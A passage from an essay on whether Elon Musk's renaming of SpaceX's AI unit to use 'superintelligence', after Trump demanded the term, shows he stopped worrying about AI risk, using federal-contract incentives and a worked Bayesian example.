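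Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Trump banned its products from federal systems. That dispute was far more serious than a disagreement over a word, but the penalties would make any executive with federal contracts more careful about annoying the president.

A new name is an inexpensive way to guard against that. SpaceX earned roughly $3.7 billion of its 2025 revenue from the federal government. If using the president's term cut the chance of losing that business by 0.1 percentage points, it would protect an expected $3.7 million of revenue a year.

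However, SpaceX may not have needed much protection from Trump. He did not carry out his 2025 threat, and NASA had no other American spacecraft in regular service that could take astronauts to the space station. Musk may have wanted to please Trump without expecting anything in return.

### The "enemy" post

Trump posted on 8 October that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" instead of "Super Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY!" AFP's *Trump says anyone who does not call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026) noted that he did not specify any consequences.

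Musk had agreed to the new name four days earlier, so the post can't have been his reason. The post may have made the change harder to abandon, since keeping "AI" after promising to drop it would have drawn attention to the company.

Stanciuc's *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term 'artificial intelligence'* (2026) points out that courts limit how far the government can press companies and the media. That protection is incomplete. In February 2025 the White House began keeping Associated Press reporters out of some events because the agency would not write "Gulf of America" for the Gulf of Mexico. So even before 8 October, Musk had some reason to think that Trump cared what people called things.

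### The word at other companies

Several AI companies were using the word "superintelligence" long before Trump's order. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, left the company and started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 to build a safe superintelligence before selling anything else. Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in the summer of 2025. Microsoft announced a superintelligence team that November and said it wanted a "humanist" superintelligence that would stay under human control.

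All three used "superintelligence" to mean something more capable than existing AI. Sutskever's company shows that someone can put the word in a company's name because of the danger.

No other company whose leader signed the Accord is reported to have changed its name after the order. Changes in vocabulary are harder to trace. AFP counted Meta among the companies already adopting Trump's term by 8 October, but Meta had used "superintelligence" for more than a year, so it is hard to tell whether it was adopting the term or continuing its earlier usage. Huang has used the two-word form for data centres, and the companies that planned to say "SI" to officials may have changed their wording only in Washington.

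Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, evidently saw no conflict between running a laboratory with "superintelligence" in its name and warning about the technology. Giella quotes a recent warning in which Wang found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people in every field. He urged leaders not to hand society over to AI.

The comparison also suggests that leaders' worry about AI had little to do with whether their companies changed names. Amodei was asking the industry to slow down and kept the name Anthropic. Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had played down fears of runaway AI and also kept their companies' names. Among the other five signatories' companies, only OpenAI has "AI" in its name, so only OpenAI faced a choice anything like Musk's. It has used its name since 2015 and hundreds of millions of people know it, whereas the name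 SpaceXAI was three months old. The age of the names explains the difference between the two companies at least as well as their leaders' beliefs do.

### When an act reveals a belief

An act is evidence that someone holds a belief only if people without the belief would be less likely to do it. Someone who carries an umbrella probably expects rain, because people who expect sunshine usually leave theirs at home. If everyone in a town carried an umbrella every day, carrying one would not be evidence that a person expected rain.

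The same test applies to whether Musk now believes superintelligence is no longer worth worrying about. As an example with invented numbers, the probability that he has stopped worrying might be 50% before taking the renaming into account. He might have a 90% chance of renaming the unit if he has stopped worrying and an 80% chance if he hasn't. In 200 cases, 100 of each kind, he would rename the unit in 90 of the first kind and 80 of the second. He has stopped worrying in 90 of those 170 cases, or about 53%, so the renaming raises the probability by only three percentage points.

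The act multiplies the odds that he has lost his worry by the probability of the act if he has lost it, divided by the probability of the act if he has kept it. Here that ratio is 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125. The table shows the result for other invented probabilities, again starting from even odds.

| Probability of renaming if he lost his worry | Probability if he kept it | Chance he lost it, given that he renamed | Chance he lost it, had he not renamed |
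|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 67% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 67% | 49% |

With the first pair of numbers, keeping the old name would have been more informative than changing it, because only 30 of the 200 imagined Musks keep it, and 20 of those are still worried. The last row shows that the renaming didn't have to be likely in either case. Nobody in August would have given a 90% chance that Musk would put "SI" in a company's name, but now that he has, only the ratio of the two probabilities affects the conclusion.

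The dispute is therefore about the second column. A critic might put the figure there much lower, because most people don't name a product after something they think could kill everyone. If Musk would have been half as likely to rename the unit if he were still worried as he would if he weren't, the renaming would be fair evidence that he had changed his mind, as in the third row.

Several facts about Musk make the higher figure more plausible. He was already warning about superintelligence when he started the AI unit in 2023, and he still named it as the goal. Being worried would not remove his need to protect his contracts and licences and to please the president. If he believes his own argument that his company has to stay in the race for everyone's sake, he might have even more reason to stay in the president's favour.

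There are innocent explanations as well. Musk may just like the word "superintelligence". He has talked about "digital superintelligence" since 2014, and he may find the term more exciting than "artificial intelligence". He may also have been joking. Tesla's first four mass-market models were meant to spell "SEXY", until Ford's claim to "Model E" led him to use a 3 instead, and DOGE shares its name with an internet meme about a dog. Quickly agreeing to a stranger's suggestion on X would be in character. SpaceX later used the name in its accounts and its partner network, so it was more than a passing joke, but Musk has followed through on jokes before.

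A taste for the word or for jokes would make Musk likely to rename the unit whether or not he was still worried. The probabilities of the renaming in those two cases would both be higher, and their ratio would be closer to one. A wish to please Trump would have the same effect, though it would be a much less innocent motive.

Musk's reply to Amodei should be treated the same way, because his defenders could cite "Dario is right" as proof that he was still worried in September. Grech argues that Musk gave up nothing by writing those words. Musk also had a competitive reason to write them. Zimmermann (2026) reported in *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* that he had admitted in July that no company had released a model as good as Anthropic's best. A slowdown that held Anthropic back would give Grok time to catch up, so Musk might have welcomed one even if he was not worried.

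Grech overstates the point a little. SpaceX earns most of its AI revenue by renting out computers, and a slower race could reduce demand for them. Stocks slipped on the Monday after the essay as investors considered that prospect. Musk also publicly took a side on a question where Trump had long opposed more regulation. The reply is some evidence that Musk was worried, but a promise to let evaluators in, like Altman's, would have been much stronger evidence.

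If Musk had defended pacing after 14 September, that would have been even stronger evidence that he thought the danger was serious. By then Trump had called the danger a hoax, and he had threatened Musk's contracts once before, so Musk would have had little reason to risk a quarrel with the president unless he was worried. Musk's apparent silence is harder to interpret. He may not have been worried, or he may have been worried but kept quiet to protect his $3.7 billion of federal business.
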